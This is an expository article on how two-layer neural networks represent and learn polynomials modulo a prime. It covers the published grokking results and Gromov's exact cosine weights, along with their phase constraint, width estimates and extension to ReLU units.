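# Exact network weights for modular polynomials built from one-variable functions

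## Polynomials modulo a prime and the network that computes them

Modular arithmetic replaces every sum or product with its remainder on division by a fixed whole number p, called the modulus. For p = 7, the sum 5 + 4 becomes 2 and the product 5 · 4 becomes 6. The possible results are 0, 1, …, p − 1. If p is prime, division by any non-zero remainder is also possible, because each one can be multiplied by another remainder, or by itself, to give 1. Modulo 7, for example, 3 · 5 becomes 1. The remainders then form a field, which is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

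Since 2022, machine-learning researchers have used arithmetic modulo a prime to study how neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers called weights, learn a rule from examples. The network is given the values of a polynomial, such as x² + y², for some of the pairs (x, y) and must predict the rest. For one family of polynomials, a formula made of cosines gives the weights without any training, and trained networks often end up with similar weights. A polynomial belongs to this family if one can compute it by applying a one-variable function to each of x and y separately, adding or multiplying the results, and applying another one-variable function to the outcome.

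### Every table is a polynomial

A task in two variables is a table with p rows and p columns, where the entry in row x and column y is the answer for that pair. Most experiments use p = 97, which gives 9,409 entries. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared training on part of such a table to solving a Sudoku puzzle. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, points out that there are p^(p²) possible tables. For p = 97, that number has 18,694 digits. Nearly all of these tables look random, with no rule for inferring a missing entry from the others.

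One might expect the word "polynomial" to cut this mass down to the orderly cases. It doesn't: every table is a polynomial. The reason is Fermat's little theorem, by which every non-zero remainder raised to the power p − 1 gives 1, while zero of course gives 0. So the expression

1 − (x − a)^(p−1)

equals 1 at x = a and 0 at every other remainder. Multiply it by 1 − (y − b)^(p−1), and the result is a switch that is on in a single cell of the table, row a and column b. Multiply each switch by the entry wanted in its cell, add up all p² products, and the sum reproduces the table exactly. No exponent in it exceeds p − 1.

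Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, proves the general statement, for any finite field and any number of variables, by using such switches and then counting. A polynomial in x and y with exponents from 0 to p − 1 has p² coefficients, each with p possible values, so there are p^(p²) such polynomials. There are equally many tables, so each table has exactly one polynomial of this kind. Green (2016), in *Sarkozy's theorem in function fields*, proves the same result differently. A non-zero polynomial in one variable of degree at most p − 1 has fewer than p roots, so it cannot be zero at all p remainders, and the case of several variables follows by induction.

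In one task that Power and colleagues tried, for example, the answer is x/y if y is odd and x − y if y is even. It equals x·u(y) + v(y), where u(y) is 1/y for odd y and 1 for even y, and v(y) is 0 for odd y and −y for even y. Both u and v are functions of a single remainder, so each is a polynomial of degree at most 96, which makes the answer a polynomial in x and y.

### The additive and the multiplicative form

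What does restrict a task is the way in which x and y meet. Call a function of one variable alone, with values among the remainders, a univariate part. It can be any function whatever, so it amounts to a list of p remainders; modulo 7, the univariate part x² is the list 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1. A task has the additive form if one can write it as

h(g1(x) + g2(y)),

with univariate parts g1 and g2, the sum taken modulo p, and a further one-variable function h, the outer function, applied to the sum. It has the multiplicative form if one can write it as h(g1(x) · g2(y)), with the product taken modulo p.

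| Polynomial | g1(x) | g2(y) | Combined by | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y)² | x | y | addition | squaring |
| x² + y² | x² | y² | addition | no change |
| x²y³ | x² | y³ | multiplication | no change |
| xy + x + y | x + 1 | y + 1 | multiplication | subtract 1 |

The last row uses the identity xy + x + y = (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) also uses this identity to treat the task as a shifted multiplication. A polynomial can have the form even when it isn't visible in the formula. For example, x² + 2xy + y² is (x + y)² written out, but its mixed term could make the task look harder than it is.

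Both forms are very rare among all tables. There are p^p choices for each of the two univariate parts and for h, so at most p^(3p) tables have the additive form and at most p^(3p) have the multiplicative form. For p = 97, each bound is 97^291, while there are 97^9409 tables in total.

Papers do not always distinguish the two forms. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a single formula, h(g1 + g2), and includes products by taking logarithms. If the sum is taken modulo p, this formula cannot represent xy. Suppose xy = h(g1(x) + g2(y)) for all pairs. At y = 1, the p values of x give p different products, so g1 must take every remainder once. At y = 0, the product is always 0, but g1(x) + g2(0) still runs through every remainder, so h would be zero everywhere, and so would xy. A similar argument shows that the multiplicative form cannot represent x + y, so neither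 form contains the other. Here too, g1 would have to take every value once, including zero, and where g1(x) = 0 the output could not change with y. Logarithms do turn products into sums, but only for nonzero factors and with a different modulus.

### The network

Gromov introduced this network as a minimal model for modular arithmetic, and *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses the same set-up. Each input number is written as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all zero except for a 1 at the number's position. Modulo 7, the number 2 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Joining the vectors for x and y end to end gives 2p input entries. The single hidden layer has N units, each of which squares a weighted sum of these entries. The output layer has p units, one for each possible answer, and each forms a weighted sum of the squares. The network's answer is the one whose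 unit has the largest output. No unit has a constant term.

Because only one entry in each one-hot vector differs from zero, the weighted sum in hidden unit k reduces to two numbers: the weight attached to x, here a_k(x), and the weight attached to y, here b_k(y). Writing c_k(q) for the weight from that unit to output q, the whole network is

output(q) = Σ_k c_k(q) · (a_k(x) + b_k(y))².

Gromov's version also divides by constants, which doesn't change which output is largest. The network has 3pN weights. With p = 97 and N = 500, a width that Doshi and colleagues use, it has 145,500 weights for 9,409 possible input pairs, so it has ample capacity to memorise the answers.

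Squaring lets the inputs interact. The square expands to a_k(x)² + 2·a_k(x)·b_k(y) + b_k(y)², where only the middle term depends on both x and y. Without a non-linear step, each output would be the ordinary real sum of a function of x and a function of y, and the network could not compute even x + y modulo p.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related network in which both inputs share one set of weights, so a_k and b_k are the same function. Such a network can compute x + y but not x²y³, because it gives the same output for (x, y) and (y, x).

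### The first layer as a lookup table

The weights a_k(0), a_k(1), …, a_k(p − 1) are p numbers that can be chosen independently, and the first layer uses x only to look up one of them. So if some choice of weights makes the network compute x + y, we can make it compute x² + y² by storing in the slot for x what used to be in the slot for x² modulo p, and doing the same for y. The number of weights and everything after the first layer stay the same. This works for any univariate part, however irregular, and the constructions of exact weights rely on this substitution.

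*Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (Kam, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) studies networks without the lookup table. Each input x is instead a fixed point on the unit circle in the complex plane, at angle 2πx/p, and the first layer can only rotate and stretch that point. The hidden units raise their sums to a fixed power k below p, and the network's single output must equal the point for the right answer. With k = 2, the output is always a weighted sum of the points at angles 2π/p times 2x, x + y and 2y, however many hidden units there are. Such a network can compute x + y, but it cannot compute x² + y² or xy whatever the power, and x − y would need k = p. A lookup table can handle x − y because it can store the values for −y as another list of p numbers. Kam and colleagues ran 585 trainings over five powers, 39 tasks and three random seeds, and their algebraic criterion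 predicted success or failure in 99.8% of them. The networks given an impossible task did not fit even their training examples.

This freedom makes training harder, though it requires no extra weights. Power and colleagues stress that in their own experiments the numbers enter as unrelated symbols, so the network gets no information about their order or size. It has to work out from the answers alone that 4 comes after 3. The freedom is also limited on the output side. The weights c_k(q) form a lookup table too, indexed by the answer, so an outer function needs no extra weights if it only permutes the remainders. Squaring does not permute them, because it sends 3 and 4 to the same remainder modulo 7.

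### Primitive roots and discrete logarithms

Multiplication becomes addition through logarithms, and remainders have logarithms of their own. For every prime p there is at least one number g, a primitive root, whose powers run through all the non-zero remainders. Modulo 7 the number 3 is one:

| Exponent r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3^r modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

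The next power, 3⁶, is 1 again, and the cycle repeats. The number 2 is not a primitive root modulo 7, since its powers are only 1, 2 and 4. Reading the table backwards gives the discrete logarithm, the exponent that produces a given remainder. For the remainders 1 to 6, the logarithms are 0, 2, 1, 4, 5 and 3.

Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. For 5 · 4, the logarithms are 5 and 4, which sum to 9. Powers repeat every six steps, so 9 counts as 3, which is the logarithm of 6, the correct product. As with ordinary logarithms, the logarithm of x²y³ is twice that of x plus three times that of y, but here modulo 6. For x = 2 and y = 5 this gives 4 + 15 = 19, which counts as 1, the logarithm of 3, so x²y³ is 3.

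The exponents are taken modulo p − 1, and using p instead is a common mistake. Hwang and Park's summary of how networks could represent each task gives p as the period for the logarithm of a product, but the period has to be p − 1. In the example just given, 9 and 3 differ by 6, so a wave with period 7 would take different values at 9 and 3 and give the wrong answer. Zero has no logarithm, so any construction built on logarithms has to handle it separately.

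A network with one-hot inputs can store the discrete logarithm as another list of values. Power and colleagues noted in 2022 that, for nonzero x and y, multiplication modulo p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the elements relabeled, and the network cannot distinguish the two.

### Cosines that add up to a spike

The last ingredient is a sum of cosines. Take a whole number n and another whole number s, and add up

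cos(2πks/n) for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

The total is n if s is a multiple of n, because every cosine is then 1. Otherwise the total is 0. To see why, we can treat each term as the horizontal coordinate of an arrow of length 1 at the angle 2πks/n. Turning every arrow by 2πs/n moves each one to where the next one was, and the last to where the first was, so the sum of the arrows stays the same. But when s is not a multiple of n, this turn is not a whole number of full circles, so it would change any non-zero sum. The arrows therefore sum to zero, and so do their horizontal coordinates.

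As a function of s, the total is therefore a spike at zero that repeats with period n. A network can use this with n = p and s = g1(x) + g2(y) − q, where q is a candidate answer. The cosines then add up to p if q is correct and cancel otherwise. Gromov's construction picks out the correct output by having each output unit compute this sum for its own q. For logarithms, n is p − 1 instead.

Frequencies k and n − k give the same cosine, so for an odd prime p the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 suffice. Their cosines add up to (p − 1)/2 at the spike and to −1/2 elsewhere. For p = 7 and s = 1, the three terms are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, which add up to −1/2.

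The lookup table here stores cosines. At frequency 1 and modulus 7, the first-layer weights for the univariate part x are 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62, which form a single smooth wave. For the univariate part x², the weights are the values of that wave at 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1, namely 1, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62. A plot of the second list looks irregular, but the network uses both lists in the same way.

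So far, this section has covered weights that someone writes down. A trained network starts from random weights and sometimes shows grokking, which means that it generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues named the effect and found that their networks learned some polynomials and not others. They saw grokking most dramatically for division modulo 97, where training accuracy was close to perfect within a thousand steps, but accuracy on the remaining pairs took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

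## 2022 to 2023: some polynomials were learned and others were not

### A small transformer and nine operations modulo 97

Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting the ones that turn symbols into vectors. Each equation was a row of five symbols (x, the operation, y, an equals sign and the answer), and the network had to predict the last symbol from the first four.

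For each operation, they trained the network on a random share of all the equations and tested it on the rest. Most runs were limited to 100,000 training steps and used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. They recorded the network's best accuracy on the unseen equations, averaged over three random seeds.

They tried twelve operations. Three of them combine permutations of five objects, and the other nine are arithmetic modulo 97:

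- x + y, x − y and x/y
- x/y if y is odd, and x − y if y is even
- x² + y²
- x² + xy + y², and the same with an extra x added
- x³ + xy
- x³ + xy² + y

The network learned to fill in the missing entries for sums, differences and quotients. It also learned the operation that switches between x/y and x − y, which Power and colleagues took as a sign that a task can be learnable without a clean algebraic description. They plotted a curve of the share of the table that each operation needed, and reported that operations needed more data if they were intuitively more complicated or less symmetric. The curves for x − y and x/y were about the same, as one would expect from discrete logarithms.

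Power and colleagues called an operation symmetric if swapping x and y leaves the answer unchanged. Networks tended to need less data to learn x² + xy + y², which is symmetric, than x² + xy + y² + x, which is not. Symmetry could help because a network that ignores the order of x and y can learn the answer for both orders from one example. If 30% of the table is in the training set, at least one order is there for about 51% of the pairs of different numbers. Power and colleagues suspected that the effect depends partly on the architecture, because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

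For x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise at any training share up to 95%, even though only about 470 of the 9,409 entries are missing at 95%. It memorised the training equations instead. A network of this size can do that easily. In a separate test, Power and colleagues scrambled the answers of up to 3,000 training equations, and the networks still reached 100% training accuracy.

This failure is weaker evidence than it looks. Power and colleagues had tuned the training settings on modular addition and permutations, which the network could learn. The result also depends on the limit on training steps. On one of the permutation tasks, when 25 to 30% of the data was in the training set, removing one further percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long, so the share of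 data a task needs depends on how long the network is trained. However, a low step limit is a much less plausible explanation for failure at 95% of the data than at 30%.

### Later runs that put numbers on the shares

The required share also depends on the details of the network. Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Exploring Grokking*, ran the published code of the original experiments for x + y modulo 97 and found that accuracy on unseen pairs began to rise only when the training share reached about 40%. With a simpler encoding and a one-layer transformer, 30% was enough for perfect accuracy after 9,100 steps, while 15% gave no improvement in 25,000 passes through the data. The sum and modulus were the same in both cases, so comparing the shares of two polynomials makes sense only if they come from the same set-up.

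Such a comparison is available from Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer modulo 97 for up to 300,000 steps, with three random seeds. Their default training share was 30%, and where that failed they looked for the smallest share that worked. These are some of their results:

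| Polynomial | Share of the table that sufficed |
|---|---|
| x + y, x − y, xy | 30% |
| (x + y)², x² − y², (x + y)³ | 30% |
| x² − y | 40% |
| xy + y | 50% |
| x² + xy + y² | 80% |
| x³ + xy | 90% |
| x³ + xy² + y | not learned |

The polynomials (x + y)² and x² + xy + y² have the same degree and symmetry, and differ only in the coefficient of xy, which is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Yet one needed 30% of the table and the other 80%.

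Some differences in these results don't come from the polynomial. Furuta and colleagues found that 2x + y needed 50% of the table, while x + y needed 30%. If each input had its own set of vectors, the factor 2 would only rename the values of x, but their transformer uses one set for both inputs.

### The same polynomials in a two-layer network

In January 2023, Gromov showed that neither a transformer nor weight decay is necessary for grokking. He trained the two-layer network with squaring units by plain gradient descent, without weight decay and using all the training examples at every step. With 49% of the table for x + y, the network first memorised and later generalised. Weight decay and more elaborate training methods made grokking happen sooner and with less data.

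His network also learned sums of univariate parts such as x² + y², for which he could write down exact weights. It learned (x + y)² and the product xy too. Polynomials that add a product to a sum took more training and data. He gave learning curves for two of them.

The first was x² + y² + xy. Gromov writes that the network reaches 100% accuracy on it only when over 95% of the table is in the training set. His learning curve is for a run trained on 73% of the table, and it levels off at about 97% accuracy on the unseen pairs. With p = 97, that run has about 2,540 unseen pairs, and the network would get about 76 of them wrong.

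Despite the 97% accuracy, Gromov concluded from the loss that the network had not found all the right features for x² + y² + xy. Accuracy measures how often the correct output is the largest. The loss, here the mean squared error, measures how far all p outputs are from their ideal values, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. The correct output can therefore be the largest by a small margin while the loss is still large. For x + y, the gap between the training loss and the test loss closed as training went on, but for x² + y² + xy it stayed wide.

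The second was x³ + xy² + y, on which the transformer had also failed. With 90% of the table in the training set, accuracy on the unseen pairs never rose above 1%. Guessing at random among 97 answers gives 1.03%, so the network had learned nothing that carried over to new pairs.

Two very different networks failed on the same polynomial, which suggests that the cause is the task, or at least something both networks share. But this is only one polynomial, and neither paper proves that longer training or other settings would also fail.

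### Three classes and no rule for telling them apart

Gromov sorted modular functions into three rough classes:

1. functions that a network learns easily;
2. functions that it learns only with a lot of data and training time;
3. functions that it doesn't learn at all, at least with the architectures that he and Power and colleagues had tried.

Sums of univariate parts belong to the first class, and x³ + xy² + y belongs to the third. He didn't assign every example to a class, but x² + y² + xy best fits the second class.

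Almost all of the p^(p²) tables belong to the third class, as Gromov notes, and a better network could not change that. Suppose a learner sees 95% of a table modulo 97, which leaves about 470 empty cells. Then 97^470 tables agree with what it has seen, one for each way of filling the empty cells. Any answer the learner gives for an empty cell is correct in exactly one out of 97 of these tables. Its average accuracy on the empty cells across all these tables is therefore 1/97, the same as random guessing, whatever learning method it uses.

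But this argument doesn't explain the failure on x³ + xy² + y, whose table is far from random. In every row with x ≠ 0, the entries at y and at −1/x − y are equal. Modulo 7, for instance, the row for x = 1 is 1, 3, 0, 6, 0, 3, 1, which reads the same in both directions. Someone who noticed this and could see 90% of the table could fill in roughly nine out of ten missing entries by copying the partner entry from the same row. Power and colleagues wrote that to a network which has only memorised, such data is effectively random. That describes the network after training but doesn't explain why it didn't learn the pattern.

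Gromov wanted a definition of complexity that one could compute. As a candidate, he proposed the critical share of data, which is the smallest share of the table from which generalisation is possible. In his experiments this share fell as the modulus grew, so larger moduli seemed to make the tasks easier. It also depends on the choice of training examples. To get a number that depends only on the task, he suggested taking the minimum over all possible methods of machine learning.

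Taken literally, this minimum wouldn't separate the classes. A polynomial in x and y of degree at most 3 has only ten coefficients. A method that assumes the answer is such a polynomial can find them from ten suitably chosen entries, about 0.1% of the table, by solving linear equations modulo 97. This works just as well for x³ + xy² + y as for x² + y². So x³ + xy² + y is hard for these networks and their training, even though a method that looks for polynomials finds it easily. Whatever separates the classes has to refer to the kind of network as well as to the formula.

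The obvious properties of the formula don't do it either:

- **Degree.** In the results of Furuta and colleagues, (x + y)³ needed less data than x² + xy + y².
- **Symmetry.** The difference x − y changes when x and y are swapped, and networks learn it easily. Swapping them in x² + xy + y² changes nothing, and it is hard.
- **Mixed terms.** Both (x + y)² and x² + xy + y² have one.

Furuta and colleagues proposed that a polynomial with mixed terms is easy if it is factorizable, by which they mean that it can be built from powers of x + y or x − y. This fits their examples, but it does not hold if "factorizable" has its ordinary meaning. The polynomial x³ + xy factors as x(x² + y), yet it needed 90% of the table. Their standard example of a polynomial that does not factor, x² + xy + y², does factor modulo 97. It equals (x − 35y)(x − 61y), because 35 + 61 ≡ −1 and 35 · 61 ≡ 1.

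Gromov came closer in his own description, where he observed that the harder functions involve both addition and multiplication and lack the additive form. But this was a remark about examples, and he wrote in the same paragraph that it wasn't clear how to predict which functions a given architecture would generalise on. At the start of 2023, the only way to find out which class a new polynomial belonged to was to train a network on it, and a failed run didn't show whether more data or more steps would have helped. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* stated Gromov's remark as an explicit hypothesis in 2024.

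## January 2023: exact weights for a sum of two univariate functions

For tasks whose answer is g1(x) + g2(y) modulo p, Gromov could write down every weight of the two-layer network with squaring units, so he did not have to train one to find out whether it could succeed. All the weights are cosines. Each hidden unit produces several waves, and the weights make one of them add up over the hidden units while the others largely cancel.

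### Three cosines for each hidden unit

Gromov sets the input weights a_k and b_k and the output weights c_k of hidden unit k to

a_k(x) = cos(2πk·g1(x)/p + α_k),

b_k(y) = cos(2πk·g2(y)/p + β_k),

c_k(q) = cos(2πk·q/p + γ_k).

The number k is the frequency of the unit. The angles α_k, β_k and γ_k are phases, which shift a wave sideways without changing its shape. For each unit, α_k and β_k are drawn at random from the full circle, independently of each other and of all other units. The third phase is not free. It has to satisfy the phase constraint

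γ_k = α_k + β_k.

Frequencies k and k + p give the same values at whole numbers, so a network with more than p hidden units uses each frequency several times, with new phases each time.

### Nine waves, one of them without a phase

Write A, B and C for the three angles inside the cosines. The hidden unit squares cos A + cos B, which gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

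The output weight multiplies this by cos C. A product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum, so each of the last four terms splits into two waves. Together with cos C itself, that makes nine. Each has the form cos(2πk·s/p + phase), with a whole number s that depends on the inputs and on the output q:

| s | Height of the wave | Phase |
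|---|---|---|
| g1(x) + g2(y) − q | 1/2 | none |
| g1(x) + g2(y) + q | 1/2 | 2α + 2β |
| g1(x) − g2(y) − q | 1/2 | −2β |
| g1(x) − g2(y) + q | 1/2 | 2α |
| 2·g1(x) − q | 1/4 | α − β |
| 2·g1(x) + q | 1/4 | 3α + β |
| 2·g2(y) − q | 1/4 | β − α |
| 2·g2(y) + q | 1/4 | α + 3β |
| q | 1 | α + β |

*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives the same list for x + y. Gromov's formula shows the phase of the first input in the two waves that contain 2·g2(y), but this is a misprint and doesn't affect his argument.

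Only the wave in the first row has no random phase. At the correct output, g1(x) + g2(y) − q is a multiple of p, so this wave is at its peak in every hidden unit, and the N units together contribute N/2. At a wrong output, its values sum to zero over each full cycle of p frequencies. The other eight waves have a different random phase in each unit, so they are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel at every output.

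The phase constraint γ = α + β singles out the first row. Without it, the wave in g1(x) + g2(y) − q has phase α + β − γ, and would cancel like the rest if γ were random too. If the constraint were γ = α − β instead, the phase would disappear from the wave in g1(x) − g2(y) − q, and the same first layer would compute the difference g1(x) − g2(y).

None of this requires p to be prime, and Gromov notes that any whole number works as the modulus. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* later extended the random-phase argument to sums of more than two terms.

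### How many hidden units are enough

The unwanted waves do not cancel perfectly. A wave of height h with a random phase has an average square of h²/2. Adding this up for the eight unwanted waves gives ½·(1 + 3·¼ + 4·1/16) = 1, so one hidden unit contributes noise of typical size 1. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of units, so the total noise from N units is about √N, while the signal is N/2.

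At 16 hidden units, the signal is 8 and the noise is 4. For p = 97, the correct output must be larger than 96 others, and the largest of 96 noise values is typically about 2.5 times the usual size, or about 10 here, so a signal of 8 isn't enough. The signal reaches 2.5·√N at N = 25 hidden units, so about half of the answers should be right at that width.

Getting the whole table right takes more hidden units. There are 9,409 input pairs with 96 wrong outputs each, giving about 900,000 comparisons. Each comparison combines the noise of two outputs, so the noise is typically about 1.4·√N. If it is roughly normally distributed, fewer than one comparison in 900,000 goes wrong once the signal is about 4.7 times that size, which happens at roughly 180 hidden units.

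Gromov plotted the accuracy of his weights against the width and found that it rises towards 100%. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, gives numbers for the same weights, averaged over 40 random draws of the phases, for x + y modulo 97:

| Hidden units N | Signal N/2 | Noise √N | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 4.0 | 19.5% |
| 32 | 16 | 5.7 | 61.5% |
| 64 | 32 | 8.0 | 95.6% |
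| 128 | 64 | 11.3 | 99.97% |
| 192 | 96 | 13.9 | 100.00% |

The rough estimate fits well. Accuracy passes 50% between 16 and 32 units, and at 128 units about three of the 9,409 pairs are still wrong.

A low loss requires far more units than high accuracy does. If we scale the weights so that the correct output is 1 and the others are 0, apart from noise, the noise is about 2/√N, consistent with the error of order 1/√N that Doshi and colleagues state. At N = 500 it is about 0.09 per output, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.008. A network with these weights can therefore give the correct answer for every input and still have a loss only slightly below that of a network that outputs zero everywhere, which is 1/97, or about 0.010.

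### Phases that cancel exactly

Random phases are convenient for the proof, but we can also choose phases for which the noise vanishes completely. Take a hidden unit with weights a, b and c, and add a second one with weights a, −b and −c. Flipping the sign of a cosine shifts its phase by half a circle, so the second unit also satisfies the phase constraint. Together the two units contribute

(a + b)²·c − (a − b)²·c = 4abc.

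A product of three cosines contains only the first four of the nine waves listed above. Each frequency uses three such pairs, with α = β equal to 0°, 120° and 240°, and γ = 2α. The three remaining unwanted waves have phases 4α, 2α and −2α. Across the three pairs, each phase takes three values spaced evenly around the circle, so these waves cancel, leaving 3·cos(2πk·(g1(x) + g2(y) − q)/p) for each frequency.

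With frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2, this takes 3(p − 1) hidden units, or 288 for p = 97. The correct output is exactly 3(p − 1)/2 and every other output is −3/2. One more hidden unit with constant weights can add 3/2 to all outputs, which makes the incorrect outputs zero. The two-layer network can therefore represent the table for a sum of two univariate functions without error.

This requires separate weights for the two inputs. In the network that He and colleagues study, both inputs share the same weights, so α always equals β and the waves in 2x − q and 2y − q also lose their phases. They prove that balanced phases remove all the other noise but leave false peaks at the outputs 2x and 2y. For x ≠ y, each false peak is half as high as the true one. The network still gives the correct answer, but by a smaller margin.

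### Replacing x by g1(x)

Gromov first derived the weights for x + y, then observed that the same proof works when g1(x) replaces x and g2(y) replaces y. The proof fixes one pair of inputs and uses only the angles in the cosines that define their weights, and the lookup table can store any angle for any input. The output weights are the same as for x + y.

An outer function is different because it acts after the sum, and Gromov could include it exactly only if it is invertible.

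As an example, take x² + y² modulo 7 with x = 3 and y = 5. The squares are 9 and 25, which leave the remainders 2 and 4, so the answer is 6. With the phases from the exact construction, the network needs 18 hidden units. One of them has frequency 1 and phases α = β = 240° and γ = 480°, which is the same as 120°. These are its weights:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
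| Its square modulo 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight as input x or y | −0.50 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Weight to this output | −0.50 | −0.99 | −0.73 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The inputs 3 and 4 have the same weight because their squares have the same remainder. For x = 3 and y = 5, the hidden unit adds 0.96 and 0.07 and squares the result, which gives 1.06. After multiplication by the output weights, this contributes 0.39 to output 6 but 1.01 to output 5, so the unit would give the wrong answer on its own.

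The six units with frequency 1 together contribute 3·cos(2π(6 − q)/7) to output q. This is 3 for the correct answer, 6, and 1.87 for its neighbour 5, so the correct answer has a small lead. The units with frequencies 2 and 3 add 6 to output 6 and subtract 3.37 from output 5. The final values are 9 for output 6 and −1.5 for each of the other six.

For p = 97, Gromov reports 100% accuracy on x² + y² both for his formula and for a trained network.

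### What trained networks have in common with the formula

To see whether training finds weights like those in the formula, Gromov compared them with the weights of networks trained on x + y by plain gradient descent and by AdamW, a faster method that adapts the size of its steps. In both cases the trained weights were approximately periodic. He extracted the three phases of each hidden unit and found that α + β − γ was strongly concentrated around zero, more so with AdamW, even though the training did not impose this constraint.

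The trained networks also had less pure waves than the formula, and their phases were not independent of each other. This dependence helps because training can adjust the phases until the unwanted waves cancel better than they would with random phases. Gromov's networks, when trained on half of the table, reached full accuracy at a smaller width than the formula with random phases.

He and colleagues examined the phases in a 512-unit network trained on the full table modulo 23. Within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, and so were their doubles, triples and quadruples. With shared input weights, the noise cancels because the doubles and quadruples are evenly spread.

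An experiment by Doshi and colleagues suggests that periodic weights help a trained network apply the rule for modular addition, and are not just a by-product of training. They trained a network with 500 squaring units on half of the table for x + y modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. The network memorised most of the wrong answers and still got nearly all of the unseen pairs right. They then ranked the hidden units by how strongly a single frequency dominated their weights, and removed them one at a time. When they removed the least periodic units first, the network lost the memorised wrong answers while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Removing the most periodic units first lowered accuracy on unseen pairs but left the memorised answers in place.

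Swaroop trained networks with 256 hidden units on 30% of the same table. With squaring units, about 47% of the units had weights of practically zero after training, and the rest of the network computed 99.6% of the unseen pairs correctly. The remaining units with clearly periodic weights satisfied the phase constraint almost perfectly.

He also stopped training once a network had memorised its training examples, when it got practically none of the unseen pairs right. From each unit he read off the strongest frequency and the three phases, discarded everything else, and built a new network from pure cosines with these values. With squaring units, the new network got practically all unseen pairs right. The same procedure applied to random weights gets only about 1 in 97 right, so the frequencies and phases must already be present in the memorising network, before grokking. But the procedure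 also adds things that network didn't have, pure waves of equal height and a single frequency for all three lists, so the result doesn't show that the network was already using this information.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect cosines. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, restate a theorem that Morwani and colleagues proved in 2023 about networks with squaring units and a width of at least 4(p − 1). It covers those that compute x + y with the largest possible margin, which is the lead of the correct output over the best wrong one for weights of a given total size. In every such network, each hidden unit consists of three cosines of the same frequency that satisfy the phase constraint, and every frequency occurs at least once. He and colleagues point out that the theorem uses an unusual measure of the size of the weights, so it doesn't directly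 describe ordinary training. It also doesn't carry over to x² + y² as easily as the formula does. Only 49 of the 97 remainders are squares, so the network has to handle fewer sums, and other weights might achieve a larger margin on those.

### ReLU units: from a plot to a proof

Most networks in practice don't use squaring as their activation function, the non-linear step in a hidden unit. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Gromov found that his cosine weights also worked in networks with ReLU and other activation functions, but these networks had to be wider. He gave a plot as evidence but had no proof.

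Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, prove that a network with Gromov's weights and random phases correctly computes x + y modulo an odd prime with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of hidden units grows. An earlier existence result for ReLU networks, in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025), uses different weights from Gromov's.

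The main step is to average the contribution of one hidden unit over its random phases. The sum of the two input weights is cos A + cos B = 2·cos s·cos t, where s = (A + B)/2 and t = (A − B)/2. ReLU keeps this product where it is positive. Averaging over t leaves (2/π)·|cos s|. By the phase constraint, the output weight is cos(2s + δ), where δ is 2πk·(q − x − y)/p. Averaging the product of the two over s gives

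(4/(3π²))·cos δ ≈ 0.135·cos δ.

This is the same wave as before, with a height of 0.135 instead of 1/2. It peaks at the correct output, and everything else in the unit's contribution averages to zero.

The noise is smaller too. Swaroop, who arrives at the same average, calculates a variance of about 0.232 at the correct output, so the noise per unit is about 0.48. The signal-to-noise ratio per unit is 0.28, compared with 0.485 for squaring units. Because the ratio for the whole network grows with the square root of its width, a ReLU network should need about three times as many hidden units for the same accuracy. This matches Swaroop's measurements, in which the cosine weights with ReLU are 58.5% accurate at 96 units, 92.2% at 192 and 99.87% at 384. Squaring units reach 61.5%, 95.6% and 99.97% at a third of these widths.

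Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to get from the average to a probability. The inequality limits how likely a sum of independent bounded terms is to stray far from its average. For a given pair of inputs, the probability of a wrong answer is at most 2p·exp(−N·Δ²/72), where Δ is 0.135·(1 − cos(2π/p)). This bound is extremely loose. For p = 97, Δ is about 0.0003, and the bound drops below 1 only at nearly five billion hidden units, while in practice 512 are nearly always enough.

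Most of the gap arises because the proposition allows any non-zero frequencies, even the same one for every unit. A wave of frequency 1 is almost as high at the neighbouring answer as at the correct one, so telling them apart takes a very large number of units. If all frequencies occur equally often, the correct output leads by an average of about 0.136 per unit, and the same inequality becomes informative at about 20,000 units. The rest of the gap is due to Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each term, and to how the proof divides up the allowed error.

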